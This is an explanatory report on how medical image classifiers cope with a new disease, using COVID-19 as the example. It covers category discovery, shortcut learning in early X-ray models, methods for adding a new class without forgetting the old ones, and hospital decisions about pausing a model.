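Category discovery automates the grouping by using what a network has learned from known classes to sort unlabelled inputs into those classes and candidate new ones. Early methods assumed that every unlabelled input belonged to a new class. That assumption doesn't suit the hospital, where a week's 399 alarms would include about 56 patients with the new disease and 343 with old conditions. "Generalized" category discovery allows such a mixture. In their survey *Category Discovery*, He, Liu and Han (2025) divide the work into learning features, assigning inputs to groups and estimating how many new classes there are. They call estimating that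 number a significant challenge in research that assumes all unlabelled inputs are new, where only a few methods attempt it.

To learn the features, a network trains on labelled images of known classes and on the unlabelled images together. For the unlabelled ones, a common method makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to recognise which copies belong together. For image i the loss is:

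L_i = −log[exp(z_i · z̃_i / τ) / Σ_n exp(z_i · z̃_n / τ)]

Here z_i and z̃_i are the features of the two copies, the sum runs over all the images in the batch, and τ is a constant. This is softmax again, with images in place of classes. The loss is small when the two copies have similar features and the other images have different ones. For labelled images, a second loss makes the features of different images of the same class more similar.

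This kind of training needs no diagnosis, so the network could learn features of a new disease as soon as images of it are in the unlabelled pile. The detectors in the earlier sections couldn't do this, because their networks had finished training. However, the basic method also pushes apart images of the same class. Rastegar, Salehi and colleagues (2024) say in *SelEx* that it tends to break classes into fragments, especially when the classes differ only in small details.

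The grouping often uses k-means, a method that represents each group by its centre. Rastegar and colleagues place one centre at the average of each known class and start the centres for new classes at randomly chosen images. The basic procedure then repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its images.

In the earlier two-feature example, diseases A and B had their centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0). Suppose three unlabelled patients have features (1, 6), (2, 5) and (3, 7), and a third centre starts at (3, 5). All three patients are closer to it than to A or B, so it moves to their average, (2, 6), and stays there as the centre of a candidate new class. If the new patients were instead near (4.5, 0), they would be mixed in with disease B, and there would be no separate group for a third centre to represent.

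Many newer methods replace k-means with a classifier that has spare outputs, and train those outputs on the unlabelled images. The network learns to make the same prediction for two altered copies of an image. An extra term in the loss favours spreading the predictions over all the outputs, so the spare outputs are used for images that don't fit the old classes well.

### How many new classes there are

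Most methods assume that the number of new classes is known in advance, which *ProtoGCD* (2025) calls unrealistic. A hospital with a pile of unusual scans doesn't know how many new diseases they show, if any.

*Freeze and Cluster* (2025) describes a simple way to estimate the number:

1. Divide the images of known classes into too many groups, such as 30 groups for 10 classes.
2. Merge the two closest groups, and repeat until there are 10. Record how far apart the closest remaining pair is.
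3. Divide the new images into too many groups, and merge them until every pair is further apart than the recorded distance.
4. Count the groups that remain.

The method assumes that new classes are about as far apart as known ones. Two new infections that both cloud the lungs might be closer together, and the method would then merge them.

Wrong estimates of the number of new classes lower accuracy. In *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025), tests on everyday photographs added new classes in five rounds, and a method that had to estimate their number lost about 5.7 percentage points of overall accuracy on average. *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) reports that guessing too few harms the new classes more than guessing too many, so it uses the highest of several estimates. That seems sensible in medicine too, because a doctor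 who looks at two groups can merge them if they are the same disease, but a disease hidden inside another group is much harder to find.

### Results on medical images

In *Generalized Biomedicine Discovery*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the discovery of new categories in four types of medical image. They withheld labels in three ways, hiding those of the rare categories, the abnormal categories, or some subtypes within each family of related categories. The third most closely resembles the emergence of a new viral pneumonia.

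They argue that ordinary anatomy dominates an image's features and drowns out small signs of disease. Their method, SCAN, finds the dominant direction u in the features of an image and removes it from the features x of each patch:

r = x − (x · u)u

The patches with the largest remainder r then get more weight. The table shows the share of new-category images that the program grouped correctly when SCAN was added to the method of Rastegar and colleagues.

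| Images | Rare categories | Abnormal categories | New subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 53.0% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| Tissue slides | 69.7% | 60.7% | 83.2% |
| Blood cells | 58.6% | 81.7% | 61.9% |
| Skin | 35.6% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Average | 54.2% | 56.3% | 53.1% |

About half of the new images therefore ended up in the right group, but only a fifth of the new skin subtypes did, although the program had been given the number of new categories. SCAN improved accuracy more for known categories than for new ones. Tang and colleagues added it to three methods, and accuracy on new subtypes rose by only 1.8 points on average. With Rastegar and colleagues' method, accuracy on new endoscopy subtypes fell by 7.5 points.

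Even a group with many errors could help a doctor. A list of 60 similar scans, half of which show the same unknown disease, is a much better starting point than a week of unsorted alarms. Tang and colleagues describe the output roughly as sets of similar cases that experts can verify, name, merge or split.

*MedXplore* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results, grouping 80.0% to 93.5% of new-class images correctly on four collections. But two of those collections are CT images of abdominal organs, where the "new class" is an organ and not a disease. The result on Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, is more relevant because some of its old and new classes look nearly identical. The improvement there is encouraging because it reduces the error this report is mostly about, which is putting images from a new class into an old one. An earlier method made this error on 14.5% of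 all the Kvasir images, and MedXplore made it on 0.8%.

MedXplore also needs the number of classes in advance. He and colleagues say their tests mainly cover diseases with fairly localised signs, so it is unclear how well it would work on a pneumonia that spreads a faint haze over both lungs.

*PHOEBI* (2026) describes a test on microscope images of bacteria in which the researchers held out one species at a time. When the program could add exactly one new group, half of the images containing the new species matched that group better than any known species. A different clustering method, with no limit on the number of groups, split the images into dozens of groups and made the program considerably worse at recognising the known species.

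### A flaw in the usual score

Some published figures for category discovery are too high because of how researchers score the results. A discovered group has no name, so the usual scoring program pairs groups with true classes in whichever way gives the most correct answers. This is fair for new groups, but the program may also rename the old classes, whose meaning was fixed by their labels.

Suppose 51 patients have viral pneumonia and 51 have a new disease (an example adapted from Wang, Xu and colleagues, *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, 2026). The classifier labels 46 of the new-disease patients "viral pneumonia" and puts 44 of the viral pneumonia patients in its new group, so it classifies only 12 of the 102 patients correctly. The scoring program swaps the two names and counts 90 as correct.

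Wang and colleagues propose keeping the old names fixed and pairing only the new groups with new classes. This lowered one method's accuracy on new classes from 38.3% to 12.6% on a collection of dried plant specimens with 683 categories, but it usually made no difference on collections with very different categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. The flaw in the usual score therefore matters most for closely related classes, which are the difficult case in medicine. MedXplore's results could be too high, because it has fixed outputs for its old classes and He and colleagues used the usual score, and nobody seems to have rescored them.

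### How doctors and laboratories recognised COVID-19

Discovery software can at best propose a group, and the history of COVID-19 shows how much more it takes to establish a new disease.

| Step | What happened | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing odd cases | In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan saw pneumonia of unknown cause and unusual CT scans | Doctors, though software could have flagged the scans |
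| Grouping them | On 31 December, city officials announced 27 cases, many linked to one seafood market | Interviews with patients, though software could have grouped the scans |
| Ruling out known causes | Tests for known infections did not explain the illness | A laboratory |
| Finding the cause | Scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus around 11 January 2020 | A laboratory to read the genome, and software to assemble and compare it |
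| Defining a case | The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first case definitions in January | Expert judgement, and a laboratory test to confirm cases |
| Assigning a code | WHO activated the emergency code U07.1 at the end of January | An administrative decision |
| Choosing a name | WHO named the disease COVID-19 on 11 February | An administrative decision |

Doctors in China already had a suitable category for the first patients. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the country set up a system for reporting pneumonia of unknown cause, so doctors could report a case without forcing it into a known diagnosis.

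A good novelty detector might have flagged some of the early CT scans, and a discovery program might have grouped them. But the scans contained no information about the market, and they could not have shown that the patients shared a new cause because, as Vega notes, the signs on the scans overlap with those of other viral infections.

Software played a large part once a laboratory had supplied the right data. Sequencing machines read short fragments of genetic material from a patient sample, and programs join the overlapping fragments and compare the result with known viruses. This comparison could show that the virus was new and that it was related to SARS. The decisive difference was in the genome, which a chest scan doesn't record.

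A case definition states who counts as having the disease. Early definitions usually required symptoms and possible exposure for a suspected case, and a positive laboratory test for a confirmed one. Changing the definition can greatly change the count. On 12 February 2020, Hubei province began to include patients whom doctors had diagnosed from symptoms and scans without a positive test, which added more than 13,000 cases in one day. Anyone who trains a model on such cases also adopts the definition used to identify them.

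### The codes hospitals used first

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which WHO maintains. WHO keeps some codes empty for emergencies, and U07.1 was one of them. An empty code is ready to use as soon as someone defines it, unlike a spare output in a neural network.

US hospitals didn't start using U07.1 until 1 April 2020. In February, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told them to use the nearest existing codes in the meantime. For a patient with pneumonia and confirmed COVID-19, the hospital entered two:

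- J12.89, "other viral pneumonia"
- B97.29, "other coronavirus as the cause of diseases classified elsewhere"

Both descriptions were true because the classification included "other" categories, which a typical closed-set classifier lacks. But they weren't specific to COVID-19, since B97.29 also covers coronaviruses that cause ordinary colds.

The CDC told hospitals not to use the code B97.29 when a doctor only suspected COVID-19, and to record the reason for the visit instead, such as fever or contact with an infected person. Tests were scarce in the US then, so hospitals must have recorded many people with the disease under nothing more specific than a fever or a cough.

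### Do forced labels hide new kinds?

*Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare* (Hardalupas, 2024) argues that AI can trap medicine in its existing categories. "Epistemic calcification" is the tendency of a system of knowledge to become rigid and resist change. A classifier contributes to this by fixing both the labels its developers chose and what counts as evidence. For example, a skin classifier that uses only photographs leaves out how the skin feels to the patient.

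Hardalupas is mainly concerned with injustice to patients whose accounts of their illness don't fit the framework, but the idea also suggests a more specific worry about new diseases. If software gives every patient an existing label, the records will contain only known diseases, and searching them won't reveal a new one.

The COVID-19 evidence mostly goes against this strong version. The sepsis model had no way to report a new disease, but within weeks its alerts had risen so much that nurses complained. The interim US codes also predated the disease, but a search for J12.89 and B97.29 together in records from March 2020 will find mostly COVID-19 patients. A sudden jump in the number of patients given an old label can still reveal a new disease.

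The claim fits much better for patients with no positive test, because a fever code is the same whatever the cause. It also fits diseases that never cause a sudden jump in cases, such as type 5 diabetes, because a steady trickle of misclassified patients doesn't change the counts. But doctors misclassified those patients for decades without using AI.

Confirming a new category also depends on what the records contain besides the classifier's output. Hardalupas discusses a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and because hospitals spend less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers couldn't have found the problem from the scores alone,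 but the records also listed each patient's chronic conditions. Similarly, a hospital can later look for a new disease among cases it has already labeled if it has kept the X-rays and blood results as well as the labels.

The best support for Hardalupas is Long COVID, the persistence of symptoms for more than 28 days after infection. Many doctors believed that COVID-19 could not last that long, and patients found that their accounts didn't fit this belief. The patients catalogued their own symptoms and published a report that defined the condition. A later search of medical records can't recover a symptom that a doctor dismissed and never wrote down.

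None of these cases shows an AI system delaying recognition of a new disease. Doctors in Wuhan were free to write "cause unknown". The risk of delay would be greater in a hospital where a program suggests the diagnosis and a busy doctor accepts it, because the program's label then enters the record as the doctor's own. Hardalupas cites research showing that people often trust automated systems even when other evidence contradicts them, and doubts that keeping a doctor involved would solve the problem.

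## Adding the new category to a model in use

Once doctors have a case definition and a laboratory test for a new disease, a hospital can label X-rays and train a model to recognise it. With COVID-19, researchers reached this stage within weeks and produced hundreds of models in 2020. Most of the problems with these models came from the images used to build them, so the images are a good place for a team adding a category to start.

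### The first COVID-19 images

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. Their search covered January to early October 2020 and found 2,212 papers. They kept 415 after reading titles and abstracts, 319 after reading the full texts, and 61 after dropping those that described their methods too poorly for anyone to repeat. They judged that none of the 61 offered a model of potential clinical use. The 258 papers dropped at the last step may have included a good model, since they say several high-quality papers failed on documentation alone.

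Many of the problems came from the sources of the images. In 16 of the 61 papers, the patients with ordinary pneumonia came from a collection of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model can do very well on such images by telling children from adults. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment by Maguolo and colleagues, who removed the lungs from the X-rays. A network could still identify which collection an image came from with an AUROC of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

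Some researchers also unknowingly tested their models on images they had used for training. People had merged several public collections and republished the result under a new name, so two collections that looked independent could contain the same X-rays. Only 13 of the 61 papers reported a test on images from an outside source, and in one of those the images were already in the training data.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, measured the damage this does. They copied the methods of the best-known COVID-19 models and trained networks on two datasets, each combining two collections.

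| | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 408, from journal figures and websites | 112,120, from one US hospital |
| Second dataset | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

The networks had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the dataset they had trained on, but 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

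The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues repeated the test and counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They did this because journals tend to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, so a network trained on those might miss milder cases in Valencia. Using simpler networks didn't close the gap either.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for what the networks were using instead. Staff usually put a small letter on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of the letter differs between hospitals. When the researchers swapped the letters between a COVID-19 X-ray and an ordinary one, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the ordinary X-ray rose from about one in a million to about 50%, even though the lungs in the image had not changed. This was a single pair of images, but swapping random patches of the same size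 had much less effect.

The images did contain real signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another program to make ordinary X-rays look like COVID-19 ones. The program clouded both lungs, as the disease does, but it also added or removed letters and altered the borders of the image. A network can use either kind of difference to classify the images, and nothing in its training favors the medical one.

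### Why both groups must come from the same hospitals

No training method can fix this if every COVID-19 image comes from one source and every other image from another. A network that learned only to recognise the source would make no errors in training, so nothing in the data could correct it. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that techniques for reducing such associations between source and diagnosis work only when the association is less than perfect. DeGrave added that these models were probably rarely or never used in clinics, so they may have wasted a lot of effort without harming many patients.

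*Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* compares the two ways of collecting images. The table gives the range of results across several networks. Recall is another name for sensitivity.

| Training images | Precision, same source | Recall, same source | Precision, other source | Recall, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups from one collection | 0.65–0.72 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
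| Groups from different collections | 0.94–1.00 | 0.77–1.00 | 0.10–0.61 | 0.04–0.80 |

The results of the networks in the first row would have looked disappointing in a 2020 paper, but these networks performed about as well on data from other sources as on data from their own. Near-perfect results on the first cases of a new disease should make a team suspicious, especially if radiologists find the same images hard to interpret, as they did in Augsburg.

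In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply X-rays both with and without the disease. Using images from the same weeks and machines also helps. The Valencia images came from one region, but the two groups still dated from different periods and partly from different hospitals, and the networks trained on them failed too. More hopefully, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that COVID-19 and other X-rays differed in sharpness and contrast in a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

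*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more images don't necessarily help, and names such shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of usable COVID-19 models a year into the pandemic. With ten thousand more X-rays from the same two sources, the network would still have the same shortcut.

The team also has to test the model on X-rays from a hospital that contributed no training data. Even this can miss some shortcuts, because DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If hospitals everywhere X-ray very ill patients in bed, a network that uses the beam direction will look accurate at all of them. Roberts and colleagues suggest adding X-rays from before the outbreak to the test, where any "COVID-19" answer must be wrong.

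When there are few early cases, tests of the model are also weak. If a team holds back ten confirmed cases for testing and the model recognises all ten, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, because a model with 74% sensitivity would recognise all ten about one time in twenty.

### Cases already in the archive

Doctors may have treated patients with the new disease before anyone defined it, so the archive can contain X-rays of it under an old label. Zhou mentions this problem and, in 2022, knew of only one very preliminary study of it.

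Archived X-rays that look like COVID-19 but are labeled "viral pneumonia" train the model to keep using the old label, when the team wants it to use the new one. Suppose the hospital has 100 confirmed COVID-19 X-rays and another 100 that look the same but are archived as "viral pneumonia". The usual training penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the proportions in the data, so the model will learn to give such an X-ray about a 50% probability of COVID-19, however long it trains.

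The team could correct the archive as follows:

1. Work out when and where the disease could have been present.
2. Search that part of the archive for the labels doctors would have used, such as "viral pneumonia" or the two interim US codes.
3. Check each patient against the case definition, with a laboratory test if the hospital has kept a blood or swab sample.
4. Relabel the confirmed cases, and remove those that nobody can settle from both the training and the test images.

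Removing the doubtful cases usually does little harm. A hospital with 5,000 X-rays of viral pneumonia can train a model almost as well on 4,900. Doubtful cases also need to be removed from the test images, because otherwise a model that correctly recognises a COVID-19 case labelled as viral pneumonia would be scored as wrong.

The new labels should come from something other than the image. Roberts and colleagues warn that results look too good when radiologists set the labels from the same scans the model later receives. Letting the new model relabel the archive by itself would be even worse, because it would then train on its own mistakes. A negative laboratory result can also be wrong, since the standard test for COVID-19 misses some infections.

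For type 5 diabetes, relabelling old records in this way would be most of the work.

### Retraining from scratch

With clean labels, the simplest update is to add an output for the new disease and retrain the whole network on all the old and new images. DeGrave and colleagues did roughly this when they took a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, gave it a new final layer with 14 outputs for old findings and one for COVID-19, and trained it on all the images together.

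The amount of computing that Zhou warns about is a serious problem for a company with billions of records, but a chest X-ray classifier needs far less. DeGrave and colleagues trained one on more than 80,000 X-rays in about five hours, using a type of graphics card sold for gaming. For most hospitals, getting access to the old images is harder than getting enough computing power. A company may have deleted them when a contract ended, or a hospital may have agreed to share them for one project only.

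Retraining also produces a different network, because training involves random choices. DeGrave and colleagues repeated their training several times to measure the effect of these choices. The standard deviation of the AUROC across runs was at most 0.006 on images from familiar sources, but 0.04 or 0.05 on images from unfamiliar ones. Two retrained models can therefore seem identical when tested on familiar sources and still perform quite differently at another hospital.

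### Fine-tuning and catastrophic forgetting

A team without the old images could continue training the existing network on only the new ones. This is called fine-tuning, and it causes the network to forget its old classes.

The reason is visible in the constants b_k that the final layer adds to each logit. For one training image, a training step changes the constant for class k by:

change in b_k = η × (y_k − p_k)

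Here p_k is the predicted probability of class k, y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and η is the step size. Suppose the builders add a COVID-19 output to the earlier pneumonia classifier. A COVID-19 X-ray gets logits of 0.5 for normal, 2 for bacterial pneumonia, 5 for viral pneumonia and 0 for COVID-19. These logits give probabilities of 93.7% for viral pneumonia and 0.6% for COVID-19. The step raises the constant for COVID-19 by 0.994η and lowers the one for viral pneumonia by 0.937η.

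In ordinary training, the next X-ray might show viral pneumonia and push both constants back. If every X-ray shows COVID-19, every step pushes them in the same direction. Suppose the constant for COVID-19 eventually rises by 4 and the one for viral pneumonia falls by 4. An X-ray of ordinary viral pneumonia that used to get the same four logits now gets 1 for viral pneumonia and 4 for COVID-19. The model classifies it as COVID-19 with a probability of 82%, although neither the patient nor the X-ray has changed.

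The same thing happens throughout the network. Mundt and colleagues explain that each update adjusts the weights to fit the current data, which overwrites features the network learned earlier. A feature that separated tuberculosis from pneumonia does not help the network recognise COVID-19, so nothing preserves it.

Stopping early limits the damage, but it also limits how well the model learns the new disease. Most of the methods below try to avoid this trade-off.

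### Replaying old examples

Replay, also called rehearsal, mixes some stored old images into the new training data. The stored X-rays of viral pneumonia then counteract the network's shift towards the new category, which nothing does when it is fine-tuned on the new disease alone. If the hospital has 500 X-rays of the new disease and only 20 of each old one, it should show each old X-ray more often, or the new disease will still dominate the training. But 20 X-rays can't represent every form of a disease, so the network may memorise them and still forget unusual cases.

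One well-known version, iCaRL, keeps a few examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose stored examples have average features closest to the image's own. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) describes iCaRL and newer variants that store features or artificial images to save memory and protect privacy.

Replay's main drawback in medicine is that it requires permission to keep old patient data. For this reason, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Incremental Learning of Medical Images* (2025) calls replay less suitable for medical use, though it notes that people favour the method for its high performance. Some researchers therefore reconstruct artificial examples of the old classes from the trained network, an approach that *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification*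 (2025) lists among the alternatives to storing raw images. This removes the need for an archive, but privacy may still be a problem because a very accurate reconstruction could resemble a real patient's image.

Stored features also require the encoder to stay fixed or nearly so. They are the outputs the old encoder produced for each image, and if training changes the encoder, they no longer match what it would produce now.

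### Penalties on changing important weights

A penalty can hold the network close to its old state without any old images. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, comes from Kirkpatrick and colleagues. It minimises:

L = L_new + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

L_new is the usual loss on the new images, θ_i is a weight in the network, and θ_i* is its value before the update. F_i measures how much the predictions on old cases change when that weight changes, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty for changing weights. If λ is 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss when F_i is 10, but only 0.0125 when F_i is 0.1. The network therefore learns the new disease mostly by changing weights that had little effect on its predictions for old cases.

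The team needs the old weights and one value of F for each weight. Someone has to compute these values while the old images are still available, so the method can't help a hospital whose supplier deleted the images without computing the values first.

The penalty also doesn't constrain the weights leading to the new output, because they had no role in the old predictions and so have no F. The logit for COVID-19 can therefore rise on every X-ray, including those of old diseases, since the new training images contain no old diseases for which this would increase the loss. The model may then give too many patients the new label even if the old features survive intact.

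A related technique, distillation, trains the updated network to give answers similar to the old network's on the images available now. It requires a copy of the old network but no old images. If the only images available are COVID-19 X-rays, distillation preserves the old answers for X-rays that look like COVID-19, but there is less reason to expect it to preserve them for X-rays of a collapsed lung.

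### Adding a class mean to frozen features

A team can avoid forgetting in the encoder by leaving it unchanged. The team runs images of the new class through the encoder and stores the mean of their features. The program then assigns each patient to the class with the nearest mean.

In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) define open-world recognition as a cycle. The system labels inputs from known classes and marks the others as unknown, people label the unknown ones, and the system then adds any new class without retraining from scratch. They would have liked to automate every step but left labelling the unknown inputs to people.

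Their score for class i is proportional to:

1 − d(x, μ_i)/τ

Here d is the distance from the input's features to the class mean, after a learned transformation, and τ is a limit. If no class has a positive score, the program answers "unknown". In the two-feature example, disease A is centred at (0, 0), disease B is centred at (4, 0), and τ is 2.4. A patient at (4, 3) is 5 away from A and 3 away from B, both more than τ, so the program answers "unknown". After the team adds a class with its mean at (4, 3), the same patient gets the new label.

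Bendale and Boult tested this on 1,000 ImageNet categories. Learning the transformation took 15 hours with 50 categories and 22 hours with 200. They then added categories by computing means, which was so fast that they didn't report the time. In the largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown categories, their program did almost 74% better than an ordinary nearest-mean classifier. Much of that gain comes from being able to answer "unknown". The ordinary classifier can't, so it got every image from the 500 unknown categories wrong. But in a smaller test, giving the ordinary classifier a threshold on its softmax probabilities improved it very little.

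Their features were designed by hand, as was common before neural networks became standard. They suggested that later systems could reuse features from a deep network, and many now do. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), for example, uses a frozen pre-trained encoder and stored class prototypes to replay old classes as features instead of images.

In a typical network, the method stores 512 numbers per class and no images. *MedCRP-CL* (2026) describes a system for outlining structures in medical images that likewise keeps only aggregate statistics, and argues that this aligns with US and European privacy rules. This is plausible for an average over 3,000 patients, but an average over the first three patients with a new disease is much closer to data about individuals.

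A frozen encoder can't learn a feature it lacks. If the new disease had its mean at (4.5, 0), near the patient that every novelty score missed in the earlier example, the boundary with B would lie at 4.25. About 40% of the patients with each disease would then get the other's label. More cases of the new disease wouldn't reduce these errors. The encoder would have to change, which brings back the problem of forgetting.

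The first few patients may also give a very poor estimate of the mean. Suppose the network computes 512 features, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the new disease differs from B by 3 in just one of them. The squared distance from a later patient with the new disease to B's mean averages 512 + 9 = 521, while the squared distance to the new disease's true mean averages 512. But a mean estimated from five patients has some error in every feature, which adds 512/5, or about 102, for a total of about 614. Patients with the new disease would therefore usually be closer to B's mean than to the estimated one, and the program would almost never use the new label.

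In this example, the team would need about 57 patients before the program recognised half of the new cases, and with 500 patients it would recognise about 90%. With only five patients, subtracting the expected error of 102 from the distance would help, but about a third of each group would still get the other's label. The example is pessimistic, because real features overlap more than this and groups rarely differ in only one. It is still a good reason to reduce the number of features when cases are few.

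### Choosing a method

| Method | What the team needs besides the new images | Keeps old patient images? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All the old images | Yes, all | Any old answer may change |
| Fine-tuning | The old network | No | Forgets old classes |
| Replay | The old network and a sample of old images | Yes, some | The sample may be too small |
| Penalty on weights | The old network and the importance of each weight | No | Doesn't restrain the new output |
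| Added class mean | The old network and the old class means | No | Can't learn new features |

Recent medical papers broadly agree on the strengths of these methods. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* cites a comparison by Quarta and colleagues in which penalties and replay could both maintain performance on medical images, but often needed careful tuning and access to stored examples. *Augmenting Continual Learning of Diseases with LLM-Generated Visual Concepts* (2025) says that accuracy on old diseases falls further when privacy rules prevent teams from storing old data. The skin-image paper on foundation models cites work by Janson and colleagues in which simple classifiers on frozen features matched or beat more complex methods. This is encouraging for hospitals because the simple option also needs the least patient data.

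However, the usual tests are easier than a real outbreak. Mundt and colleagues point out that most researchers split an existing benchmark's classes into groups, train on one group after another, and rarely examine how much the order of the groups matters or how similar the classes are. Unlike the first COVID-19 images, the new class in these tests also comes from the same source as the old classes and has plenty of correct labels.

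Hospitals can also train a network together without pooling their images. In federated learning, each hospital trains the network on its own patients' images and shares only the changes to the network. The network could then learn from COVID-19 and ordinary X-rays from many sites early on. But *UniPrompt-CL* (2025) notes that federated learning doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, so the hospitals would still have to combine it with one of the methods in the table.

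A hospital that still has its old images should probably retrain on everything, since avoiding most of these problems is worth five hours of computing. If the images are gone, or there are only a few dozen cases so far, an added class mean is a reasonable temporary measure. The team can compute it in minutes and easily remove it if it works badly.

### What the new class does to the old ones

Even the mildest update changes the answers for old diseases. In the two-feature example, diseases A and B have means at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a spread of 1 in every direction. The team adds a new disease with its mean at (4, 3) and the same spread. The program assigns each patient to the disease with the nearest mean and has no "unknown" option.

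The boundary between B and the new disease runs halfway between their means, where the second feature equals 1.5. In a normal distribution, 6.7% of cases lie more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so 6.7% of B's patients are now closer to the new mean than to their own. Nearly all of them get the new label; the exceptions, fewer than one in a thousand of B's patients, are closer still to A. Similarly, 6.7% of patients with the new disease lie on B's side of the boundary and still get an old label.

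| Disease | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| B | 97.7% | 91.2% |
| New disease | 0% | 93.1% |

The model hasn't forgotten anything in the technical sense, because neither the encoder nor the means of A and B changed. But the new disease's mean is close to B's, so some patients with B are now classified as having the new disease. A is further away, and its results hardly change. A team that checked only the average over the old diseases would see a drop of about 3 percentage points and could miss that almost all of it was in B.

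The loss matters more while the new disease is rare. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients with B and 10 with the new disease. The program gives the new label to about 66 of the patients with B and 9 of those with the new disease, so only 12% of the patients with that label have the disease. To account for the disease's rarity, the team could move the boundary to about 3.0, the best position for these numbers. That reduces the errors on B's patients to about one in 1,000 but misses half of the new cases. As the outbreak grows, the best boundary moves back towards 1.5 and then past it, so somebody has to keep adjusting it.

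Thresholds based on a model's confidence also need resetting after an update. In the earlier pneumonia example, an X-ray with logits of 0.5, 2 and 5 got a 94.3% probability of viral pneumonia. If the team adds a COVID-19 output that gives this X-ray a logit of 4, the probability of viral pneumonia falls to 70.0%. A program that sends every case below 80% to a radiologist would now send this one, although its logit for viral pneumonia hasn't changed. The novelty detector needs a new threshold too, because COVID-19 is now a known category and should no longer trigger an alarm.

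The team therefore has to retest each category separately, not just the new one. It should look most closely at the old diseases that the new one resembles, and at the hospitals that supplied few of the new images. This requires labelled X-rays of every old disease, and the model must not have trained on those images. A hospital that has deleted its old images can still add a class mean, but it must collect fresh cases of the old diseases to measure how the addition changed the model's performance on them.

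## Running and changing a medical system before the update is ready

Weeks or months can pass between the first suspicion of a new disease and a tested update that recognises it. Until then, the hospital has to decide what to do with its current version. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, but hospitals also have milder options.

### Warn, restrict or switch off

The hospital can keep the program running and warn the staff, for example with a notice that "viral pneumonia" may now include a disease the program has no category for. This takes almost no money or effort, and doctors can still use the program for the diseases it already covers. But it relies on busy doctors to remember the warning and act on it.

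Raising the alert threshold reduces the workload, but it may remove useful alerts. In the sepsis study, the average hospital went from about 40 alerts a day to 57. To get back to 40, it would have to drop the 17 with the lowest scores. If COVID-19 patients tended to score high, many of those 17 would belong to other patients, including some in the early stages of bacterial sepsis, when a warning is most useful. In a classifier that names diseases, a higher minimum confidence sends more uncertain cases to doctors but doesn't catch mistakes made with high confidence.

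If the program mostly labels the new disease "viral pneumonia", the hospital can also have a radiologist read every X-ray with that label. At two minutes each, 80 such X-rays a day take under three hours. This works badly if the program gives the new disease many different labels, and it misses infected patients whose X-rays look normal.

Switching off makes sense when the program does more harm than good. Suppose its answer for a patient with a known disease brings an average benefit b, compared with having no program, and its answer for a patient with the new disease does an average harm h. If r is the share of patients with the new disease, the program is worth running while:

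(1 − r) × b > r × h, which means r < b / (b + h)

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the hospital should switch the program off once more than 10% of patients have the new disease. That share differs between wards, so the hospital may be right to switch it off in the emergency department and keep it in a clinic that prepares patients for planned operations.

A novelty detector can help estimate r. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 5% of ordinary scans and 40% of scans showing the new disease. If the share of flagged scans rises from 5% to 5.7%, then r is about 0.7/35, or 2%. But nobody can measure the 40% rate until there are confirmed cases. If the detector flags only 20% of scans showing the disease, the same rise means nearly 5% of patients have it.

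### Who decides, and what they need to see

In their study of sepsis alerts, Wong and colleagues write that health systems that use AI have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable its alerts quickly. They suggest that a hospital's AI governance group could help with the monitoring. A committee that meets monthly is too slow to make the decision itself, so it should set the limits in advance and authorize a named senior doctor on each shift to act on them. That doctor should be able to restrict or stop the program without waiting for the supplier, and know what staff will use in its place.

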